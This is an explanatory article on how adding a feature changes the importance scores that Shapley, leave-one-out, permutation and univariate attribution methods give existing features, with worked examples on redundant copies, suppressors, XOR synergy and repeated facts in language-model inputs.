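# How Adding a Feature Changes the Importance of Existing Features, and When the Change Signals a Faulty Attribution Method

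## What importance scores measure and why they depend on the other features

An attribution method gives each input of a predictive model, or each column of a dataset, a number for how much it matters. The inputs are called features (for example, a patient's age or a day's temperature), the quantity to predict is the target, and the number is the feature's importance. People compute importance scores to see what a model relies on and, often, to learn about the process that produced the data.

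Adding a feature can change the importance of an existing one, even though the existing feature's values stay the same. *The Berkelmans-Pries Feature Importance Method* (Pries, Berkelmans and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example. Let X be a fair coin flip recorded as 0 or 1, and let the target Y equal X. The paper's score, which belongs to the Shapley family defined below, ranges from 0 to 1 and gives X an importance of 1 because X determines Y completely. When an exact copy of X is added as a second column, X still predicts Y just as well, but its importance drops to 1/2 and the copy gets the other 1/2.

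Whether a change in a feature's importance after another feature is added is a malfunction depends on what the score measures, and attribution methods differ on this more than the shared word "importance" suggests. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, quote Hama, Mase and Owen as saying that "there is no ground truth for variable importance", only a choice among definitions that each involve some tradeoff.

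### The value of a set of features

A local importance score describes one prediction, such as how far an applicant's income moved a credit model's output for that applicant, and it can be negative. A global score describes a whole dataset or population. The two can disagree because a feature can determine the prediction in one unusual case but hardly matter on average. SHAP, the best-known Shapley-based method, produces local scores, though users often average their absolute values to get a global ranking.

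Most of these scores start from a value function, a rule v(S) that says how much a set S of features is worth. In *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) define v(S) as predictive power, the amount by which expected error falls when the best predictor that uses only S replaces the best constant guess. The empty set is therefore worth 0. If the error is squared error, dividing v(S) by the target's variance gives R-squared, the fraction of that variance that the best prediction from S explains. Using cross-entropy, a standard error measure for predicted probabilities, makes v(S) the mutual information, which is the average drop in uncertainty about the target from learning the features in S. Local scores need a different value function, commonly the model's expected output given the values of the features in S for the one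 case being explained.

The marginal contribution of feature i to a set S is the gain v(S with i) − v(S). If this gain were the same for every set, it would be the feature's importance. Covert and colleagues note that this happens only in very simple cases. Usually the gain depends on which features are already in the set. With 20 features, each one has 524,288 marginal contributions, which a method must summarize as a single number.

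*Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes a large group of methods in terms of three choices: how to remove features from the model, which model behaviour to track (such as its error or the probability of one class), and how to summarise each feature's effect. The first two choices determine the value function. The families of scores below differ mainly in how they summarise each feature's effect.

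### Four kinds of score

Univariate importance is v({i}), the value of feature i on its own. It is useful for screening features, or for deciding whether one cheap measurement would be enough without the others. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, call it marginal importance, which is easy to confuse with "marginal contribution".

The leave-one-out importance of feature i is the value of the full feature set minus the value of the set without i. With R-squared as the value function, it is the drop in R-squared from removing i. Analysts usually compute it by training a second model without the feature. Verdinelli and Wasserman recommend a slightly modified version of it over Shapley values, partly because its meaning is easy to state, whereas they question what a Shapley value of 7.2 means.

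Permutation importance starts from one fitted model and involves no retraining. The analyst shuffles the column of feature i, so that its values land in the wrong rows, and records how much the model's error grows. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, write it as

E[ L(Y, f(shuffled Xᵢ, other features)) ] − E[ L(Y, f(X)) ]

where f is the model, L is the error on one case and E is the average over cases. For a linear model with squared error, *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (2025) derives a score that depends only on the feature's coefficient and its variance. The algebra gives twice the squared coefficient times the variance.

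Shapley importance is the feature's marginal contribution averaged over all orders in which the features could arrive. Lloyd Shapley devised the rule in the early 1950s to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players; here the features are the players and v is the game. For n features,

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, including the empty one, and |S| is the number of features in S. The factorials look worse than they are. As Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, explain, the weight on S is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the members of S come before i.

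Take two independent features whose effects on the target simply add. On its own the first has an R-squared of 0.3 and the second 0.2, so together they have 0.5. With n = 2, the set S is either empty or holds the other feature, and both cases have weight 1/2:

φ(1) = 1/2 × (0.3 − 0) + 1/2 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.3

φ(2) = 1/2 × (0.2 − 0) + 1/2 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.2

Univariate and leave-one-out importance give the same 0.3 and 0.2. If the model is linear, permutation importance gives 0.6 and 0.4 in units of the target's variance, a different scale but the same ranking. However, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen point out that, with squared error, univariate, leave-one-out and Shapley importance coincide only in very special cases, such as when independent features have additive effects.

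Importance scores differ in how they weight a feature's marginal contributions according to how many other features are already present. Univariate importance uses only the contribution to the empty set. Leave-one-out, as *WeightedSHAP* (2022) explains, uses only the contribution to the largest possible set, while the Shapley value averages over all set sizes, giving each size equal weight.

### The Shapley axioms

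Shapley values are appealing partly because they are the only scores that satisfy four requirements: efficiency, symmetry, the null-feature property and linearity. Efficiency means that the scores of all features sum to the value of the full set. Symmetry means that two features get the same score if they make the same marginal contribution to every set. The null-feature property means that a feature gets a score of zero if its marginal contribution to every set is zero. Linearity means that if a value function is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.

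In the coin-flip example, efficiency requires the scores of X and its copy to sum to 1, and symmetry requires them to be equal, so each score is 1/2.

The null-feature property covers fewer features than one might expect. Suppose the target is 1 when two fair coin flips differ and 0 when they match (the XOR rule). Neither flip helps predict the target on its own, but neither is a null feature, because each determines the target once the other is known. A feature can also fail to be null because it resembles a useful one. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, simulated a target that depends on only one feature and added a second feature with a correlation of 0.6 to the first. The second feature still received a positive Shapley-based score, because it helps predict the target when the first is absent. They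 regard this as likely to produce false discoveries. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, discussing a similar proxy, write that sharing credit with it "is not an error". The disagreement is about purpose. Someone looking for the features that a prediction cannot do without should not want proxies to receive credit, but this is probably desirable when dividing credit among several measurements of the same thing.

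### Why the other features are part of the question

When a dataset has only one feature, that feature's univariate, leave-one-out and Shapley importance are all the same number, v({1}), which makes the effect of adding a second feature easy to see. The table shows how feature 1's importance changes when one other feature is added, using R-squared as the value function.

| What joins feature 1 | Feature 1 by itself | Univariate, after | Leave-one-out, after | Shapley, after |
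|---|---|---|---|---|
| An independent feature with an additive effect | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| A stand-in with correlation 0.6 and no effect of its own | 1 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| An exact copy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The other coin flip in the XOR example | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Only the univariate score stays the same in every row, because v({1}) involves no other feature. An added feature that scores higher can still lower an existing feature's rank. Leave-one-out importance is defined using the full feature set, and Shapley importance using every subset, so both can change when a feature is added.

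Permutation importance is missing from the table because it needs a particular fitted model, and it depends on the other features through that model. A coefficient in a linear regression describes the effect of one input with the others held fixed, so it generally changes when an analyst refits the regression with another correlated input. Ewald and colleagues construct an extreme case in which two features, X₁ and X₂, are identical, the target is unrelated to either, and the model predicts X₁ − X₂. The prediction is therefore always zero, and the expected squared error is 1. Shuffling X₁ stops the two features from cancelling and raises the error to 3. X₁ therefore gets a permutation importance of 2, which comes entirely from its relation to X₂ inside the model, since X₁ carries no information about the target.

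The coin flip example shows that a score cannot both divide up the total value and be independent of the other features. A score that didn't depend on the copy would leave X at 1. The copy predicts equally well, so it would also get 1, and the sum would be 2 when the total value is only 1. Anyone who wants efficiency therefore has to accept that scores change when features are added. Verdinelli and Wasserman question efficiency instead, since they see no clear reason why importance should sum to the total value, least of all when features interact. But a score without efficiency can still depend on the other features. Leave-one-out importance is not efficient (the two identical coin flips get 0 each), and in the table it changes more than the Shapley value does.

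These scores measure a feature's role within a given set of features, so changing the set changes what they measure. Ewald and colleagues illustrate this with a doctor who has several biomarkers for a disease. The doctor may want to know whether a biomarker is associated with the disease at all, whether measuring it is strictly necessary once all the others are available, or only whether two or three particular biomarkers could replace it. The answers can differ without contradicting each other, and the last two questions have no meaning until someone lists the other biomarkers.

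In practice, people often encounter this as a disagreement between methods. Ewald and colleagues describe a data scientist who trains a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict daily bike rentals from 12 features over 731 days. Permutation and leave-one-out importance both place temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of 2011 among the top six features, but rank them differently. *ModelLens* (2026), which presents a system for choosing a suitable AI model for a task, gives a clearer example. A candidate model's name and text description each help a good deal alone, but add much less when the system already has the other. Comparing leave-one-out scores with Shapley scores reveals this overlap, which leave-one-out scores alone don't show because they measure only what is lost when a feature is removed from the complete set.

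Researchers disagree about whether an importance score should discount a feature for overlapping with others. Verdinelli and Wasserman call this effect "correlation distortion" and propose, as an axiom, that importance should not depend on how a feature is correlated with the rest. Reyero Lobo and colleagues respond with the example of house prices, where the number of rooms and the floor area carry much the same information. A discount is right for someone measuring what each feature contributes uniquely, but it may not be for someone who only cares whether a feature is useful for prediction. This position seems more careful because it makes the answer depend on a stated aim. It also implies that a fall in a score is not evidence of a fault until one knows what the score was for.

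### What "non-monotonic" means

A score would be monotonic if adding features could only ever push it in one direction. Attribution scores are often non-monotonic: as features join the dataset, the importance of an unchanged feature can go up on one addition and down on the next. (The word here has nothing to do with whether a prediction rises steadily with a feature's values.)

An example that Yasenov and Adams-Cohen use for another purpose shows both movements in one feature. Z and W are independent, normally distributed features with variance 1, and the target is their product Z × W plus noise. A third feature, Q, is an imperfect proxy for Z; assume their correlation is 0.9. The value of a set of features is the variance it explains, which is at most 1.

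When Z is the only feature, its importance is 0, because without W even the sign of its effect is unknown. Once W is added, the two features together explain all of the variance, and the Shapley importance of Z rises to 0.5. If the proxy Q is then added, W and Q together explain 0.9² = 0.81 of the variance without Z, so Z contributes only 0.19 when it is added last. Z comes last in 1/3 of the possible orders of the three features. In another 1/6, it comes after W but before Q and contributes 1, and in the rest it contributes nothing. Its Shapley importance therefore falls to 0.19/3 + 1/6, or about 0.23. Over the same steps, the leave-one-out importance of Z goes from 0 to 1 to 0.19, while its univariate importance stays at 0.

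Adding Q raises W's Shapley importance from 0.5 to 0.635, because W now has two possible partners and at least one of them is more likely to be present already when W is added. Q lowers one feature's score and raises another's, so the new feature alone doesn't determine the direction of a change.

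## How a redundant feature lowers the importance of another

In the last example, adding the proxy Q cut the Shapley importance of Z by more than half, because Q carried most of the same information. A feature is redundant when other features carry some or all of its information about the target. How much redundancy lowers a feature's score depends on the importance measure, how closely the copies match the feature, and how many copies the dataset contains.

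### Exact copies

In the coin-flip example, adding a clone (an exact copy) halved the original feature's Shapley importance and cut its leave-one-out importance to zero. Verdinelli and Wasserman calculate the scores for any number of copies. In their example, the target is βX₁ plus noise, X₁ has a variance of 1, and the dataset contains d identical features, including X₁. The first feature added explains β² of the target's variance, and the rest add nothing. Each feature is first in 1/d of the orders, so each has a Shapley importance of β²/d. With β = 3, X₁'s Shapley importance falls from 9 when d = 1 to 0.3 when d = 30. Its leave-one-out importance is zero whenever d is 2 or more.

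They consider both results misleading because the target still depends strongly on X₁. They would rather say that the importance of X₁ cannot be estimated, since no amount of data can separate its effect from that of an identical feature. But they also say that which answer is correct "is a matter of opinion".

### Noisy copies

Most redundant features in real data are imperfect copies. Suppose z is a patient's true average blood pressure, and two readings are X₁ = z + e₁ and X₂ = z + e₂, where z and the two errors are independent and all have a variance of 1. The task is to predict z. Half of the variance of a single reading is signal, so X₁ alone has an R-squared of 1/2. Averaging two readings cuts the error variance to 1/2, and together they reach 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3. After X₂ joins, the scores of X₁ are:

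Shapley: 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × (2/3 − 1/2) = 1/3

Leave-one-out: 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6

The first reading's importance score falls even though adding the second reading improves the prediction. With k readings, the total R-squared is k/(k + 1). Each reading has a Shapley importance of 1/(k + 1) and a leave-one-out importance of 1/(k(k + 1)).

| Readings | R-squared of all together | Shapley, each | Leave-one-out, each |
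|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The correlation between any two of these readings is only 0.5, so dilution doesn't require near-duplicates.

*Decorrelated Variable Importance* (Verdinelli and Wasserman, 2021) gives a formula for linear models that shows why leave-one-out importance drops so fast. A feature's importance equals β², the square of its coefficient, times the variance of the part of the feature that the other features cannot predict. If the feature has a variance of 1 and the only other feature is normally distributed and has correlation ρ with it, the importance is β²(1 − ρ²). A correlation of 0.5 removes a quarter of the score, and a correlation of 0.9 removes 81% of it.

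Many partly redundant features can together lower the importance of a perfect predictor. Catav, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance*, consider a target that equals X₁ exactly, plus other features that each have a correlation of 0.5 with X₁. They note that the Shapley importance of every feature, including X₁, approaches zero as the number of features grows. The decline is slow. With R-squared as the value function, X₁ scores about 0.48 with ten features in total and about 0.11 with a hundred. X₁ still ranks first in both cases, far ahead of the others, so the ranking alone doesn't reveal the problem, but an analyst who discards every feature that scores below 0.2 would discard X₁ in the hundred-feature case.

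A feature can also lose importance when the features that influence it are added. Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, describe a chain in which X₁ influences X₂, X₂ influences X₃, and X₃ influences the target, with independent noise of variance 1 entering at each step. X₃ alone explains 3 units of the target's variance. Adding X₁ and X₂ lowers the Shapley importance of X₃ to 11/6 and gives X₁ 2/6 and X₂ 5/6, although neither adds information about the target once X₃ is known. Zheng and Raskutti conclude that measuring a feature's contribution and deciding whether it is redundant are different problems, and they propose a separate score for the second.

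### The protein example

Catav and colleagues also give an example in which duplicating a feature reverses a ranking. Three features f1, f2 and f3 are independent fair coin flips, and the target is f1 AND (f2 OR f3). With mutual information as the value function, the Shapley scores are 0.65 for f1 and 0.15 each for f2 and f3. After three more copies of f1 are added, each of its four columns scores 0.15, while f2 and f3 rise to 0.18 each and rank as the most important features.

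The steps in between, calculated from the same definitions, show when the order changes:

| Columns holding f1 | Each f1 column | All f1 columns | f2 and f3, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.18 |

Adding one duplicate of f1 cuts f1's score by slightly more than half, so the combined score of f1 and its copy also falls slightly. This happens because f1 adds more information to a predictor that already has f2 and f3 (0.75 bits) than to one with no features (0.55 bits). With more copies, one of them is more likely to be added early, when f1 contributes least. Adding a copy early also raises the scores of f2 and f3, which contribute more once f1 is present.

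Catav and colleagues consider a scientist who suspects that a certain biological mechanism causes a disease and measures many proteins that the mechanism affects. Because the measurements are highly correlated, each new protein lowers the Shapley scores of the others, and these proteins appear less important than some unrelated marker that the scientist measured only once. Catav and colleagues also warn that a biologist who samples many metabolites, the small molecules that cells make and consume, from one suspected pathway may overlook them all because of their low scores.

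This is troubling because the scores partly reflect how the scientist designed the study. A colleague who measured only one protein from the same mechanism, in the same patients, could find that protein ranked first. Both calculations are correct, but neither ranking measures how strongly the mechanism is tied to the disease.

### How training has the same effect

The examples so far assume the best possible predictor for every set of features. Many importance scores instead come from one trained model, so they also depend on how the training algorithm handles redundant features.

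A random forest tends to spread its use across redundant features. At each split in a tree, the algorithm considers a small random selection of features and uses the best one. In *PFI, LOCO and Correlated Features*, Altmann gives the example of a forest that predicts heart attacks from a person's weight yesterday. If the analyst adds today's weight, the two columns are equally useful, so some trees will split on one and some on the other, and the importance of weight will be divided between them.

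The lasso is a linear regression whose penalty on the total size of the coefficients pushes many of them to exactly zero. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, cite earlier work showing that the lasso tends to discard most of a set of correlated features and keep one more or less at random. The discarded features then have a permutation importance of zero, and a new training run may keep a different one. Catav and colleagues describe a similar outcome when a model predicts workers' salaries. If previous salary is among the features, the model may rely on it almost entirely, so education and experience look unimportant even though they helped determine that salary.

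For permutation importance, Gregorutti and colleagues derived the size of the dilution. Suppose p features all have correlation c with one another and correlation τ with the target, everything is normally distributed, and all variances are 1. The best linear predictor gives each feature the coefficient τ/(1 − c + pc), and the permutation importance of each is

2 × [ τ / (1 − c + pc) ]²

With τ = 0.7 and c = 0.5, a single feature has a permutation importance of 0.98, compared with 0.44 for each of two features and 0.03 for each of ten. Permutation importance falls faster than Shapley importance because it squares the coefficients, which shrink roughly in proportion to 1/p. Scores from forests of 1,000 trees, trained on simulated data with between 2 and 62 correlated features, closely followed the formula.

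Gregorutti and colleagues also showed how this drop in importance can mislead someone choosing features. In one simulation, two features had a correlation of 0.7 with the target and 0.9 with each other, and four independent features had a correlation of 0.6 with the target. The formula gives each of the two stronger features about 38% of the score of a weaker one, and the trained forest ranked both below the other four. When they removed one of the pair and retrained, the other rose to first place. They therefore recommend recomputing the scores after every removal, so that the ranking reflects only the features that remain.

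Later work found that permutation importance can also err in the other direction. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) reports that permutation scores can "vastly over-emphasize correlated features". Shuffling yesterday's weight creates records of people who weighed 60 kilos yesterday and 110 today. The training data contained nobody like that, so the forest's predictions for them can be far off, and the extra error counts as importance. In Altmann's simulations, four features had equal effects on the target. As the correlation between the first two rose from 0 to 0.99, the forest's permutation scores came to rank them clearly above the other two, while their leave-one-out importance fell almost to zero.

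The two sets of simulations seem to conflict partly because they held different quantities fixed. Gregorutti and colleagues fixed each feature's correlation with the target, while Altmann fixed the coefficients, which makes each of the two correlated features a better predictor as they grow more alike (its own correlation with the target rises from 0.5 to about 0.8). Still, because of the extrapolation problem, redundancy doesn't guarantee that a forest's permutation scores will fall. The documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used Python machine-learning library, describes the more familiar outcome, in which shuffling one of several collinear features barely affects the model's performance.

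Training can also exaggerate a feature's loss of importance. Verdinelli and Wasserman simulated a linear target with 21 equally correlated features and estimated a rescaled leave-one-out score whose true value does not depend on the correlation. Standard random forests underestimated the score, and the underestimate grew with the correlation. The estimates were much better when they fitted a linear regression first and trained the forest only on its residuals. In a case like this, the error comes from the forest, since the true score does not change.

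### Repeated facts in a language model's input

Long documents often repeat facts. A report may state a figure in a chart, in the text beside it and again in the summary. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, studied how this repetition affects attempts to trace a language model's answer to its source. In one test, they gave four models six-page extracts and a question about a fact in them. They then covered the place a benchmark listed as the fact's source and checked whether the answer was still correct, which amounts to a leave-one-out test on that place.

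When the fact also appeared elsewhere in the extract, 76% to 94% of the correct answers stayed correct after the researchers covered one instance of it. Only 20% to 53% stayed correct after they covered every known instance. So 41% to 56% of the correct answers became wrong only when every known instance was covered. Covering random areas of the same size had a far smaller effect. The percentages are rough because they rest on only 25 to 32 answers per model.

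Yuan and colleagues also ran ContextCite, which deletes random combinations of text blocks and fits a linear model to estimate how much each block affects the answer. A block whose fact was repeated elsewhere received about a third of the score of a block whose fact appeared once. Together, all the instances of a repeated fact received about as much as that single block. ContextCite therefore divided the credit among the instances, much as Shapley values divide it among clones. By contrast, covering one instance at a time often made the answer seem not to depend on the fact at all.

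This affects systems that act on such scores. Yuan and colleagues discuss EVICT, which withholds an answer if covering the cited passage does not change the answer, on the theory that the model did not use the passage. If one of the tested models had cited exactly the places the benchmark listed, this rule would have rejected 86% of its correct answers about repeated facts.

In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) design a score to give no credit for repetition. It measures how much information a passage provides about the model's output beyond the rest of the input, rescaled so that the scores sum to 1. They motivate it with a traveller who hears the same directions from person A and then from person B, and they argue that A should get most of the credit and B almost none. But they also prove that two exact duplicates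 both score zero, so A would get no credit either. This proof also contradicts their claim that adding a redundant passage leaves the scores of existing passages unchanged, because adding an exact copy drops the original's score to zero. Their score is a form of leave-one-out importance and has the same weakness with clones.

### When the fall is right, and what it hides

If a score is meant to divide credit, a feature's score should fall when a copy of that feature is added. Suppose an AI search engine bases an answer on two websites that state the same fact, and its operator wants to share the revenue with them. The answer is no more valuable with both sites than with one, so paying each the full amount would mean paying twice. Leave-one-out scores would give neither site anything. The obvious solution is an equal split, which Shapley values produce. *MaxShapley* (2025) uses Shapley-style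 attribution to credit the sources behind generated search results fairly. However, splitting credit by page can reward copying. If one publisher posts the same fact on three pages and a rival posts it on one, the first publisher would collect three quarters of the money.

A low score is easy to misread when the purpose is to learn about the world. *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (Catav, Ernst and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the paper with the protein example, contrasts an engineer who wants to know which genes a model uses with a scientist studying the disease, who regards highly correlated genes as equally important because they carry the same information. Shapley values give identical genes equal scores, but those scores depend on how many of the identical genes the study included.

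As a result, a group of features can matter a great deal while each member looks minor. In the formula of Gregorutti and colleagues, with the same correlations as before and 62 features, each feature has a permutation importance of about 0.001. Together the features explain 96% of the target's variance, but their scores add up to only 0.06. Leave-one-out scores have a related problem. They can show that either of two clones is dispensable, but they don't measure the effect of removing both, so an analyst who deletes every feature with a score of zero could lose all of the information those features carry.

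The usual remedy is to score the group as one unit. For leave-one-out importance, the analyst removes all the members together. For permutation importance, the analyst shuffles their rows together, which preserves the relations among them. In the 62-feature case this gives a score of 1.93, close to the maximum of 2. For Shapley importance, the group joins each order as a single player. If the four columns of f1 become one player, the scores return to their values before the duplication, 0.65, 0.15 and 0.15. The group's 0.65 is more than the sum of the four separate scores, 0.59, so a group's score has to be calculated directly.

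The analyst still has to decide which features form a group, and leaving one out can distort the result. If the analyst removes three of the four columns of f1, the fourth still supplies the same information, and the group's leave-one-out importance is zero instead of 0.75. Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest starting with the feature of interest, repeatedly adding the remaining feature most correlated with the group, and plotting the leave-one-out importance at each stage. The ordinary version of the score never falls as the group grows, and a steep rise when a correlated feature joins suggests that redundancy was hiding the group's importance. The score can also rise because the added feature is important in its own right, so interpreting the plot requires some knowledge of what the features measure.

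Yuan and colleagues tried to automate the grouping of repeated facts. Their system has a model write down the fact in a passage, searches the document for other places that might state it, and asks the model to confirm each one. In three models, covering everything the system found cut the share of surviving answers from 76–86% to 32–38%. This was 78% of the reduction they got by covering all the copies they had identified in advance. The search found only about 55% of the pages that contained a copy, but a group score needs only the copies in the model's input. A simpler rule, which covered every block containing the same key number or phrase, removed the answers more reliably, but it also covered three times as much of the page, including many blocks where the number meant something else.

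A group score shows that the mechanism behind a set of proteins matters, but it doesn't show which protein to measure if the budget allows only one. To choose one, the analyst needs each protein's univariate score or a comparison of how well each protein represents the whole group.

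## How an interacting or suppressing feature raises the importance of another

A new feature can also raise the importance of an existing one, as W did for Z when the target was their product. This happens when the two features have synergy, meaning they are worth more together than the sum of what each is worth apart. The target may depend on a combination of the two features, or the new feature may help a predictor remove noise from the old one.

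### Exclusive-or

In the XOR example, where the target is 1 when exactly one of two fair coin flips X1 and X2 is 1, each flip is worth 0 alone and the two are worth 1 together. When X2 joins X1, the scores of X1 therefore rise from 0 to the following values:

Shapley: 1/2 × (0 − 0) + 1/2 × (1 − 0) = 1/2

Leave-one-out: 1 − 0 = 1

Both scores for X1 are correct. The earlier score was 0 because X1 alone contains no information about the target. The new score is higher because a predictor with both columns is always right, while removing X1 reduces it to guessing. A method that still gave X1 a score of 0 after X2 was added would be wrong. In *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance*, Janssen, Guan and Robeva (2023) argue that importance should often increase as features are added, since each new feature may reveal synergy that was unavailable before.

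An analyst who screens features one at a time and drops those with zero univariate importance would therefore discard both flips before they could appear together.

Milder versions of this effect occur in real data. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) analysed 1990 house prices in 20,433 California districts. Longitude and latitude had the highest leave-one-out scores, but most of that importance came from interactions, because each coordinate is of limited use without the other to pinpoint a location.

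### A suppressor, step by step

Suppose one microphone records a voice z plus the hum d of a machine, and a second microphone, placed beside the machine, records only the hum. The features are X1 = z + d and X2 = d, where z and d are independent, each with variance 1, and the task is to predict z. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) introduces the problem with the same pair of features.

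X2 is uncorrelated with the voice and has an R-squared of 0. Half of the variance of X1 is voice, so the best predictor from X1 alone is X1/2, with an R-squared of 1/2. With both features, the predictor X1 − X2 recovers z exactly and R-squared is 1. X2 is a suppressor: it predicts nothing alone, but it improves prediction by removing noise from X1. The scores of X1 after X2 joins are:

Shapley: 1/2 × (1/2 − 0) + 1/2 × (1 − 0) = 3/4

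Leave-one-out: 1 − 0 = 1

| Score | X1 by itself | X1 after X2 joins | X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Univariate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shapley | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Regression coefficient | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| Permutation | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The regression coefficient on X1 doubles because adding X2 lets the predictor subtract the hum and count the rest of X1 in full. Without X2, a high reading on X1 could be voice or hum, so the best predictor counts only half of it. Permutation importance rises the most, to four times the target's variance, because a shuffled X1 no longer cancels the hum in X2, which then adds error to the prediction.

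If the second microphone also adds its own independent noise with a variance of 1, so that X2 = d + e, three numbers match those for the two blood pressure readings in the previous section. X1 alone has an R-squared of 1/2, its correlation with X2 is 0.5, and the two features together have an R-squared of 2/3. Yet X2 raises the Shapley importance of X1 from 1/2 to 7/12, while the second blood pressure reading lowered that of the first from 1/2 to 1/3. The correlation between two features therefore doesn't determine whether adding one raises or lowers the importance of the other. The blood pressure readings share signal, while the microphones share noise. The only R-squared that differs between the cases is that of the second feature alone, which is 1/2 for the second reading and 0 for the second microphone.

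### Synergy without interaction

A model contains an interaction when it cannot be written as a sum of functions of one feature each. The model X1 − X2 has none, because raising X1 by one unit raises the prediction by one unit whatever the value of X2. Yet the two features show a synergy of 1 − 1/2 − 0 = 1/2. So synergy in the value function is not the same as interaction in the model, and a rise in a feature's score is not evidence that the model contains an interaction.

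König and colleagues derived a formula that separates the two sources. Let g₁ + g₂ be the best predictor that is a sum of a function of X1 and a function of X2, and let h be whatever the best unrestricted predictor adds to it. With explained variance as the value function,

v(1,2) − v(1) − v(2) = Var(h) − [ Var(E(g₁ | X2)) + Var(E(g₂ | X1)) + 2 Cov(g₁, g₂) ]

The first term on the right is the interaction's contribution, which is never negative. The bracket measures dependence between the features' effects. Its two variances measure how much of each feature's effect can be predicted from the other feature. This redundancy always lowers the total. The covariance can have either sign. For the original microphones, g₁ = X1, g₂ = −X2 and h = 0. The two variances are 1 and 1/2, and twice the covariance is −2, so the synergy is 0 − (1.5 − 2) = 1/2, all of it from dependence.

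In another example from König and colleagues, half of the students in a class do their homework, which is worth 4 exam points, and half attend a review session, which is worth 2. Students who do their homework tend to skip the session, and only a quarter of the class does both or neither. Attendance alone does not predict the exam score, because attenders and non-attenders both average 3 points. The benefit of the session exactly offsets the points attenders lose by doing their homework less often. Once homework is known, attendance accounts for all the remaining variance. The points add, so again there is no interaction.

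A model can also contain a strong interaction but have zero synergy, because redundancy between the features exactly cancels the interaction's effect. This happens when the target is X1 + X2 + √6 × X1 × X2 and the two features are normally distributed with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. Every set of features then has the same R-squared as in a plain sum of two independent features.

| Example | First alone | Second alone | Together | Synergy | From interaction | From dependence |
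|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Voice and hum | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Homework and review session | 0.75 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Two blood pressure readings | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Interaction cancelled by redundancy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.26 | −0.26 |

Shapley and leave-one-out scores are calculated from the values alone, so neither score can distinguish the last row from a model with no interaction and no redundancy. To tell them apart, an analyst also has to fit an additive model and measure how much worse it predicts.

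König and colleagues also found what looks like suppression in data on 6,496 wines. Residual sugar had one of the two highest leave-one-out scores for predicting quality, but most of that score came from cooperation with other features. Sugar makes wine denser, but the two have opposite effects on quality, so their effects cancel unless the model has both measurements.

### Whether a suppressor deserves importance

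In work on psychological prediction in 1941, Horst described suppressors as variables that improve a forecast without being related to the outcome. Under Conger's revised definition of 1974, a suppressor is a variable whose inclusion increases another variable's regression weight. The hum meets both definitions, and including it raises the coefficient of X1 from 1/2 to 1. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, point out that the definitions in this literature partly contradict each other, and that some make sense only for linear models.

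Suppressors are useful for prediction, but there is a dispute about how people interpret their importance scores. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) describes a disease marker whose normal level differs between the sexes, although the disease is equally common in both. A good model uses sex to correct the marker. A clinician who sees that sex is important to the model may wrongly conclude that sex is related to the disease.

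Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue against crediting suppressors in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. They propose that a feature should get a non-zero score only if it is statistically associated with the target, and argue that most uses of attribution depend on this. They also question what it means for a model to "use" a suppressor. In the microphone example, a louder hum raises X1 and X2 equally and leaves the prediction unchanged, so the output is independent of the hum. Likewise, a hiring model might give weight to a protected attribute such as sex because the weight removes that attribute's influence from the other features. The attribute's high score would then wrongly look like evidence of discrimination.

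Many popular methods fail this condition. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived formulas for a two-feature classification problem with one suppressor. Permutation importance, SHAP and LIME (which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model around it) all gave the suppressor a non-zero score. Keeping only the top-ranked features may not remove the suppressor, because its weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature. They reported a score of exactly zero for one Shapley method based on R-squared, but it used a shortcut that never refits the model. In the microphone example, the shortcut gives X1 alone a value of 1, although X1 alone explains only half of the variance. With refitting, the hum gets a score of 1/4.

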